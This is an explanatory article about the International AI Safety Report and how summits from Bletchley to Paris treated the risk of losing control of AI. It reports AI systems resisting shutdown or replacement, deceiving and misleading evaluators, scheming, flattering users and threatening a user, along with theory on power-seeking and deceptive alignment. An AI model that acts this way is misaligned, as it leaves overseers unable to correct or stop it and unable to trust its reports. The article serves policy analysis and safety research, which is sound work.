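# The International AI Safety Report and its role in summit debates on loss of control

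## The Bletchley commission and the interim report of May 2024

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such systems can do, what harm they could cause and which technical methods might reduce that harm. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who holds the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Governments agreed to support the project in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Interim Report appeared in May 2024, the 2025 Report in January 2025 and the 2026 Report in February 2026. Among other topics, all three cover loss of control, the possibility that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

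Governments wanted a shared account of the evidence because they expected to negotiate over AI. Six days before hosting the summit, Rishi Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that countries had no common understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together on them without one. He proposed a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the attending countries and organisations and inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Sandle reported for Reuters in *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (2023) that Sunak also named AI escaping human control as a worst-case danger that day.

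That worst case had a large place in the British plans. The organisers' briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), narrowed the focus to misuse by bad actors and loss of control over advanced systems. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand added its name a year later. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it.

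In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirmed that a catastrophe was possible but did not say how likely it was. The phrase "issues of control" could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores its instructions to a system that nobody can switch off.

The delegates also disagreed about which risks to prioritise. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". But some of the roughly 150 people present suggested that harms to democracy, human rights and equality might be just as urgent. They could all support better evidence, and on 2 November the countries agreed to back a report on the state of the science.

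### Who writes it and who decides

In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government named Bengio as chair and promised to provide the secretariat. The writers would summarise existing research rather than produce new findings. They would cover only "frontier AI", the summit's name for the most advanced general-purpose models, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

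Three months later the UK government set out the division of labour in more detail in a short document of principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the report's scope, content and wording. Each participating country nominates a member to the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the writing, comments on drafts and receives a near-final version. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

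The first product of this process was the Interim Report, formally titled Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The writers stated that they collectively had "full discretion" over its content. A disclaimer at the front adds that the report does not represent the views of Bengio, any other individual contributor, or any of the supporting governments. The secretariat was housed in the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. Bengio addressed this in a foreword, writing that the UK government had agreed that the scientists should have complete independence.

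The interim report kept to the rule against policy advice almost throughout. It said that policymakers should judge how much caution to show toward an ambiguous risk. But its conclusion includes a mild passage that is hard to read as anything other than advice. The passage invokes the precautionary principle to argue that reaching consensus is urgent and that the risks deserve more money and effort.

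Sunak's comparison with the IPCC holds for the project's aim but not for its procedure. IPCC member governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in discussion with the scientists who drafted it, whose role is to keep every change consistent with the underlying report (IPCC, 2024). Governments then "accept" the full report, which means that they recognise it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through the wording.

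*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) puts the IPCC's whole process at five to seven years, with representatives of 195 states taking part in the approval. It also mentions accusations that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. In return, governments gain a stake in the result. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's bureau, credit the approval sessions with "broadly shared ownership" of the science, in a passage reproduced in *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the practice. A government that has negotiated a sentence will find it awkward to disown it later. Governments did not negotiate the AI report in this way, so Bengio's team could finish in six months and publish findings that some governments disliked, but ministers remained free to dismiss them.

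After a July 2024 workshop of AI and international relations experts, Pouget and colleagues called the Interim Report the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But they objected that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control, that only a few dozen mostly high-income countries took part, and that the writers had no way to use classified or proprietary data. The lack of such data especially limits assessments of loss of control, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the newest information about what those models can do. Who should run such assessments in the long term was already an open question, and it later became a dispute.

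### What went into the Interim Report

The Interim Report came out on 17 May 2024, according to the UK government's page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Seventy-five experts contributed. The panel had nominees from 30 countries (the 28 of the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand), the EU and the UN. Some were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led a writing group of sixteen.

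Bengio excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The report still cited company work, because companies had driven most of the recent advances and published a good share of the research, but it marked those references with an asterisk. Preprints also got an asterisk if at least half of their authors worked for AI companies. Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, also came from a company, the Sony Group.

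The interim report covered only AI at least as capable as the best general-purpose systems of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. General-purpose AI need not be nearly as capable as artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people on nearly all cognitive tasks. A model can count as general-purpose within a single field, as does AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. The report excluded autonomous weapons and "narrow" AI, which is built for one task or a few similar ones.

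An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Such agents barely worked in May 2024, but companies and researchers were trying hard to build them. The worry about losing control is mostly about what happens if they succeed.

### Losing control of AI agents

The interim report covers loss of control in about three pages. It classifies the risk as a malfunction, alongside faulty products and biased outputs and separate from malicious use. This classification is imperfect, since the report also mentions people who say they want to develop uncontrolled agents on purpose.

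The interim report defined loss of control as possible future scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. (The phrase about having no clear path to regaining control dates from the 2025 Report.) This narrow definition excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as an agent deleting the wrong files before its operator shuts it down. The report added that a lack of control isn't harmful in itself but makes various other harms much more likely.

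Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all pioneers of computing, raised the worry about loss of control decades ago. Bengio and the writing group explained that it had recently grown more prominent, partly because some researchers had come to think that sufficiently advanced agents might arrive sooner than they had expected.

People could lose control of AI systems partly because developers can't always get a system to pursue what they intend. A system can "game" an objective by achieving it in a way that nobody wanted. Chatbots in wide use in 2024, for example, shifted their stated views toward the user's, whether or not the user was right, and received better feedback as a result. Some researchers had observed that gaming can become more common as systems grow more capable, because a more capable system can find more ways to achieve the same objective. But some newer, more capable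 systems were easier to control than their predecessors because tools for training and oversight had improved. The interim report did not predict which tendency would prevail, and the evidence was insufficient to tell.

In more theoretical work, researchers have used mathematics to model idealised agents that pursue a goal and plan ahead. They found that with enough planning ability, many such agents would hinder people who tried to interfere. The agents would tend to gather resources, disrupt oversight and avoid deactivation. This behaviour doesn't require malice, because being switched off would stop an agent from reaching almost any goal.

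How well these models apply to real systems depends on where the systems' goals come from. Most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have a lot of influence over what their systems pursue. Some philosophers also dispute that all of the behaviours follow even from a random goal. For more realistic conditions, the interim report cited one mathematical finding and some early experiments, which it considered only weak support for the concern. It also cited case studies in which AI systems had learned, unprompted, to induce false beliefs in others because doing so helped them achieve a goal.

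Control can also slip away with no resistance from the machine at all. Automation saves money, so firms and governments come under pressure to hand over decisions, and people who rely heavily on an AI agent find it harder to supervise it. The writers were particularly uneasy about automated decisions in government, the military and the courts. (The 2025 Report would separate this passive kind of loss of control from the active kind, in which the AI system itself undermines human control.)

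The risk of losing control of an AI system would be greater if it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, persuade people, automate AI research, or replicate and adapt without help. Planning and memory would also add to the risk, because they let an agent work on its own for longer. All of these abilities were limited in the systems of early 2024.

The interim report did not assume that a permanent loss of control over AI would be disastrous. It noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in huge numbers without causing the internet to collapse. Some researchers had described scenarios in which far more advanced AI agents cause catastrophic harm to people who stand in the way of their goals, but the report called these hypothetical because no existing system behaved like that.

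Experts broadly agreed that the AI systems known in 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control, "due to their limited capabilities". Their reassurance came from those limits, not from trust in the systems' behaviour or their developers' safeguards, so it could last only as long as the limits did.

Experts disagreed about loss-of-control scenarios involving future systems. Some thought them implausible, some thought them likely, and others thought them unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Much of the disagreement was about whether sufficiently capable agents would arrive in the medium term, and whether technical and governance solutions would be ready by then. On the first question, the Interim Report notes elsewhere that some experts expected slow progress, others rapid, and others extremely rapid.

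The interim report also explained that the disagreement was hard to settle because there was no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is, or for predicting when the relevant abilities might appear. Expert opinion could offer some guidance in the meantime but "cannot replace research". The best-known example of such opinion was less informative than it looked, because the statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority but did not explicitly mention loss of control.

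This account is honest about an immature field, but it was of limited use to a minister. The Interim Report gave no numbers for the three camps, so a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means a small minority or half the field. A government could pick the camp it liked and cite the report in support. The report also did not finish the strongest argument for acting early. If the risk is large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress on technical problems in AI safety, but the report left open whether that progress would need many years of preparatory work. If it would, governments that wait for experts to agree will lose time they need for that work.

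### The Irish entries and Bengio's list

Panel members who still disagreed at the end could have their views printed in an annex. Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. Seoighe found the report's general tone "excessively negative". Although the writers stressed that the future of AI is open, he thought their language could suggest that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

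In the other entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and set out regulatory as well as technical approaches that could reduce such risks. Seoighe also considered the lack of human rights assessments, which can catch problems before anyone develops or deploys a system, a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a specific claim about loss of control. The other 31 panel members may not have agreed with every line, however, since objections in the annex were public and the contributors wrote in the summary that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". Pouget and colleagues cited the complaint about tone when they discussed the focus on risk, and pointed out that many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI.

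Bengio closed with a note on how the next edition should improve, and attributed many of the shortcomings to lack of time. The next edition should draw on more research, make clearer how convincing a given study is in light of its methods, and synthesise the evidence into more concise judgments. Companies and civil society groups would now be able to submit evidence. Bengio also promised more on the environment and on the "AI divide" between countries that can develop this technology and countries that can't, and a clearer distinction between the types of AI in scope and those outside it. The promise to assess studies by their methods was probably the most important for loss of control, because that section relies on idealised mathematics and a few early experiments.

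### Seoul, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired, opened four days after publication. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met on 21 May. The main text of their declaration, which the UK government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), mentions neither the report nor losing control over AI. The report appears in the annex, a statement of intent on safety science, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). There the leaders affirmed that they intended to use assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate".

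Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. This wording covers both what a model could do and what it tends to do. The ministers listed this risk immediately after the risk that AI might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also asked for more empirical data on highly agentic systems.

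This is much more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control", and the list overlaps with the dangerous abilities in the Interim Report. It is unclear whether the ministers drew on the report, which had been public for five days and which they did not cite in that paragraph. Elsewhere they "note the publication", a cool phrase in diplomatic language, and say that they look forward to the final version. China, Brazil and Ireland are missing from the ministers' list of countries, although all three had joined the Bletchley Declaration and had nominees on the panel.

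The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would count as severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Bengio's full report was also due before then.

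## What the January 2025 report says about loss of control

The full edition came out in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with 96 contributors, up from 75. Companies now took part as reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI, whose tests supply some of the newest evidence on loss of control, is not listed. The section on loss of control grew from about three pages to about nine. Because Bengio's team stopped writing on 5 December 2024, the section's statements about existing AI systems describe those of late 2024.

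The new definition of loss of control drops the May 2024 reference to harm. It requires only that AI systems be beyond anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Control here means being able to oversee a system and adjust or stop it if it behaves in unwanted ways. The definition therefore includes a system that permanently escapes control but does no harm, and excludes one that briefly does great damage before its operator shuts it down.

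### Passive and active scenarios

In a passive scenario, people lose control without the AI system resisting them. They hand important decisions to it and then stop overseeing them in any meaningful way, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because they trust the system. Studies of "automation bias" report many cases of people complacently accepting what an automated system recommends. Competition may also lead a company or government to delegate more than it would like.

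In an active scenario, the system undermines control, for example by hiding what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. Someone might want this to happen. Some AI researchers hold that humanity should give way to superior AI, and the report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". Other people might want to cause harm, or to protect a system from outside interference. Without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could be enough to cause a loss of control. The report found little work on safeguards against this, and limited evidence about how many people would want to try it.

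Most researchers have studied unintended active loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report concentrates on it too. This focus is a drawback because passive loss of control doesn't require a system to have any special ability to escape, so the limited abilities of the systems of late 2024 are no reassurance about it. The section on loss of control says experts agreed that existing systems posed no meaningful risk of *active* loss of control, but the executive summary leaves out the word "active".

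### Ten capabilities

The International AI Safety Report says the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether some would then do so.

The January 2025 report lists ten "control-undermining capabilities" that researchers, often at leading AI companies, had proposed. Five are acting as an agent, general research and development, AI development, offensive cyber capabilities, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a system making and maintaining copies or variants of itself). Four involve dealing with people: deception, persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) and scheming (finding ways to reach a goal by evading oversight). The tenth is situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running. All ten terms describe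 only behaviour, so a system can "scheme" in this sense without having feelings or thinking as people do.

Nobody knew which combination of these capabilities would be enough for an AI system to undermine human control. That depends on what people connect the system to and how well they monitor it. AI progress could itself improve monitoring, so the level of capability needed may rise as systems get better.

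The newest results came from tests of all ten capabilities that OpenAI ran or commissioned before releasing its o1 system in 2024. The tests found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation reported strong advances on theory-of-mind tasks and concluded that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple scheming. The report described the overall advance since May 2024 as modest. That seems fair, but the evidence was thin, because many of the capabilities had no widely accepted benchmark and researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the results. The report also warned that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems.

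### Why a system might use them

An AI system that could escape human control would not necessarily try to. The International AI Safety Report therefore examines why a system might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Some systems had already shown misalignment. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin its user. Whether such failures are early signs of worse ones depends on what causes them.

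One cause is goal misspecification, in which training feedback rewards something other than what the developers want. As an example, the report describes a study in which people under time pressure gave feedback on an AI system's text summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly false but convincing ones.

The study was somewhat different. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training models to produce what people rate highly.) The people under time pressure, who had three minutes per question or ten per program, judged the models' work before and after training, but they did not supply the training signal. That came from other sources, such as a website where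 users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

After training on those votes, people approved the question-answering model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The report's description of the answers as increasingly false is therefore inaccurate. The actual result is arguably more worrying than that description, because an ordinary training signal was enough to produce it.

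In late 2024, it was still unclear whether more capable AI would make this problem easier or harder to solve. People find it harder to judge work on complex tasks. But human feedback had already made models much less likely to produce offensive text, and some experiments suggested that AI can help people give quicker or more accurate feedback.

Misalignment can also arise when the feedback is correct. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this case to explain that a set of different goals can be consistent with the same training, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the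 training record equally well. The International AI Safety Report calls this goal misgeneralisation. It found little evidence that this was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI at the time, and noted that more varied training examples typically reduce such errors.

A system with situational awareness could misgeneralise in a worse way, by learning to behave well only while someone is watching. The 2025 Report compares this to a dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is at home. This would be deceptive alignment, a form of misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears benign. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that misaligned systems would act as people prefer only while they expect a penalty for doing otherwise, and would seek power more directly once they noticed that training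 had ended. Sören Mindermann was also the scientific lead of the 2025 Report. The Report is more cautious than the paper, describing such behaviour as a theoretical possibility for sufficiently capable systems and stating that the evidence had "not yet shed much light" on how likely it is.

Most studies of deceptive alignment used artificial set-ups, which may be a poor guide to how models deceive when nobody deliberately trains them to. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The method did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

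### The mathematics of avoiding shutdown

Some researchers think mathematics supports the concern. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled an ideal agent that always takes the best action for its goal. They proved that in many environments, for most goals, the agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations instead of being stuck on one final screen. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally.

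A made-up example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an agent has one possible outcome if it is shut down and three if it stays on, any of which it can choose. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest value in six of them. In the other 18, the agent can reach its favourite outcome only by staying on. Three quarters of the possible goals therefore favour staying on, although none of them involves a wish to survive for its own sake.

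If an agent that stays on can reach n outcomes, the fraction is n/(n+1), which approaches one as n grows. Krakovna and Kramar derive the same fraction for a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, provided that its goal is picked at random from all the goals that fit its training record.

But training does not pick goals at random. Suppose that, in the example, training made each of the six goals that favour shutdown ten times as likely as any of the others. The chance of getting an agent that prefers to stay on would fall from 75% to about 23% (18 out of 78). A different training process could push it above 75%, so the 75% figure does not carry over to real systems. The report states that some key models wrongly treat all ways of generalising from training as equally likely, and that the findings don't directly imply that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice.

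Turner and colleagues themselves pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good goal. Krakovna and Kramar list further assumptions, such as that the agent gives a lot of weight to the distant future and that it learns a goal at all. That last assumption may be the weakest for general-purpose AI models, because researchers did not have a good understanding of what a "goal" is in such a model and could not observe one directly.

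*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), published after the report, adds another limit. In many situations no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others, so the tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The tendency is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the mathematics is least useful for predicting the behavior of the systems that researchers can safely test.

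### Expert disagreement and the pace of progress

The January 2025 report describes the same three expert views as the May 2024 report, ranging from loss of control being implausible to it being likely. It again gives no numbers for these groups.

The International AI Safety Report says that AI systems are unlikely to develop sufficient capabilities for loss of control within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case the possibility cannot be ruled out. It also describes the evidence as compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, so part of the dispute about loss of control is about how fast AI will advance.

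This explains some of the spread in expert opinion. A person who expects slow progress has good reason to be relaxed about the next several years. But it can't explain why some experts consider loss of control likely, which is a much stronger claim than "impossible to rule out". Those experts must also believe that capable systems would use their abilities against people, which the conditional doesn't cover.

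An expert who expects faster AI progress can be less worried about loss of control than one who expects slower progress, if they disagree about how likely a system is to use its abilities to escape control. Assume for simplicity that extremely rapid progress is certain to produce the necessary abilities and that slower progress never does. One imaginary expert gives extremely rapid progress a 5% chance and thinks it 90% likely that some system would then use its abilities to escape control, so she puts the risk at 4.5%. Another gives extremely rapid progress a 50% chance but thinks such behaviour only 1% likely, and puts the risk at 0.5%.

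The section also gives no threshold for "extremely rapid". If the phrase means "fast enough to produce these capabilities in several years", the conditional is true by definition. The section has no data on whether the experts who expect the fastest progress are also the most worried. The conditional therefore restates the disagreement more than it explains it, though it does show governments what to monitor.

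After the report was written but before it was published, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, it made a breakthrough that he and many others had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and wrote that they were relevant to risks including loss of control.

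Bengio did not revise the section's conclusions. There was no public information yet about how o3 would do on open-ended real-world tasks, and he wrote that nothing confirmed or ruled out major new risks. He asked people to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had become more capable since they were written. o3's results made the faster scenario more plausible, but neither the note nor the section gives a way to tell how much more.

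### Consequences and preparation

Losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report kept its earlier comparison with computer viruses, which have not brought down the internet. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary virus can't plan ways around the people removing it, and planning is among the capabilities in the report's table. At the other extreme, some experts take seriously the possibility that humanity could be marginalised or go extinct, much as human control over the environment has threatened other species. Researchers had described the paths to such outcomes only in general terms.

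The Interim Report had left open whether solving the technical problems would require many years of preparation. The 2025 Report says that if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take substantial advance work, both on technical safety and on the capacity to evaluate and govern AI. If progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time for that work. The report weighs this against the drawbacks of preparing for something that may never happen, and calls the choice the "evidence dilemma".

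### The Singapore Consensus and the EU's definition

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), repeats the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and quotes in full the executive summary's version of the passage about the three camps, which omits the word "active". It also cites newer evidence that AI systems had used their limited abilities against people's wishes in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced.

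The endorsement was not independent, because Bengio sat on the planning committee and Mindermann helped coordinate the writing. Still, researchers from competing companies and countries accepted the passage as a fair description of their disagreement. They concluded that the field needs better ways to assess the risk, such as attempts to calculate how often a given control method would succeed.

In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind it, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Report, was a vice-chair. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code lists loss of control as one of four categories of risk that need particular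 attention. Companies that sign the Code have to look for such risks before major decisions, such as releasing a new model.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) compares the two definitions. The Code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't require that the loss be permanent, or that the model be outside everyone's control. This probably suits a rule for companies, which can test whether their own model obeys a shutdown command but can hardly test whether the world could recover from its escape. The Code's definition is also much easier to meet. A model that ignored one shutdown command in a hundred would arguably meet it, but would not meet the 2025 Report's definition as long as somebody could still cut the power.

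## The Paris summit and the reception of the 2025 report

Bengio's team published the 2025 Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Its 96 contributors included nominees of the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 governments. The United States and China were both among those governments, which Euronews' *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* described as a rare case of cooperation. Euronews also said the Report should outlast changes of government, such as Donald Trump's return to the White House nine days before publication.

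In a foreword to the report, ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom promised that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". This was a strange promise, because people had already adopted the technology before anyone knew how to make it safe. The *International AI Safety Report* itself states that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

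### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's team had to make a disagreement among experts useful to ministers without recommending any policy. They did this by describing an "evidence dilemma", which they applied to AI risks in general and not only to loss of control. Because AI sometimes improves suddenly, governments often have to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The report gives students cheating with AI as an example of a sudden risk, since it went from negligible to widespread within a year.

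The International AI Safety Report also mentions two ways to soften the dilemma, both of which companies and governments were already developing. One is to agree in advance that specific evidence of danger will trigger specific safeguards, which lets a company go ahead until somebody finds a problem. The other is to make developers provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the experts' disagreement matters. Suppose preparing for loss of control costs 1 unit, being caught unprepared costs 100, and preparation always works. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of losing control is above 1%. A government should therefore prepare if it believes an expert who puts the chance at 4.5%, but wait if it believes one who puts it at 0.5%. The 2025 Report does not provide a way to tell which expert is right.

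The January 2025 wording leans toward early action. The worst outcome it gives for acting early is a measure that proves "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "make mitigation impossible". Anyone who thinks bad rules do real damage will find this lopsided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned instead of "ineffective or even harmful policies". The original wording still has some merit, because a government can repeal a bad law, although it often doesn't, while loss of control by definition leaves no clear path back. But this argument only holds if the risk is likely enough to worry about, which experts dispute.

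Others have the opposite worry, that calls for more evidence favour delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises politicians, investors and academics who want regulation to meet a high standard of evidence. Its target is not the 2025 Report, which Casper helped write. The paper points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar demands to put off regulation, and that AI companies can withhold the relevant evidence. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

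Casper and his co-authors propose treating two kinds of rules differently. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules, which are more like nutrition labels, govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document how they would shut a system down. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They also address two objections to process rules, that they are a burden and that they would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that the major developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding of them, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers.

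One of their targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. Seven of the seventeen also worked on the 2025 Report, two as writers and five as senior advisers, so the dispute involved members of Bengio's own team. The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence before "highly committal policy", and Casper's group concedes that a lack of understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Both want incident reporting, and they differ mainly on whether governments should require it now.

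Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a harder line in a post that Casper and colleagues quote. He would depart from existing regulation only once we understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. This test is reasonable for scams or hacking but works badly for loss of control, because the systems that might cause it did not exist when he wrote, so nobody could have measured the risks they would add.

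The dilemma soon appeared in American policy advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted it and built directly on the 2025 Report. The California report also described gathering evidence as complementary to measures that need not explicitly regulate the industry, such as encouraging companies to take out insurance.

### Three days in February

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley's had been the AI Safety Summit, and changed the agenda to five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that the summit's scope would be broader than that of the previous two. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment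 in French AI.

Bengio presented the Report at the École normale supérieure on 6 February, four days before the main summit. It is less clear what happened to the Report after that. The fullest account is *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. RUSI, a British security think tank, published the commentary, but it does not represent RUSI's views. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to a back room, and that participants had to arrange their own sessions on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He adds that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for a different summit, but his account fits the official agenda.

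"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," US Vice President JD Vance said on 11 February, adding that he had come to talk about AI opportunity (Shivaram 2025, for NPR). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, an Associated Press story in Value the Markets. Macron, who spoke after Vance had left, also favoured cutting red tape, but DW reported that he still wanted regulation so that people could trust AI.

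### The statement and the refusals to sign

The text of the final statement was older than Vance's speech, so the speech does not explain what the statement leaves out. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February. The version that EU officials circulated the next day, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same paragraph on safety as the final one.

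The US may have applied pressure earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary cites a report in *The Times* that the US had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If that is true, the US got at most one of its three demands, because the final text refers repeatedly to the UN and has a passage on AI and energy.

The full text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. In the paragraph on safety, the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", although elsewhere they wanted to avoid market concentration.

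The statement doesn't mention catastrophic or existential risk, or losing control of AI. At Bletchley, governments had mentioned "issues of control", and in Seoul, ministers had mentioned models that evade human oversight. The Paris statement also doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report. For scientific advice, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate UN body.

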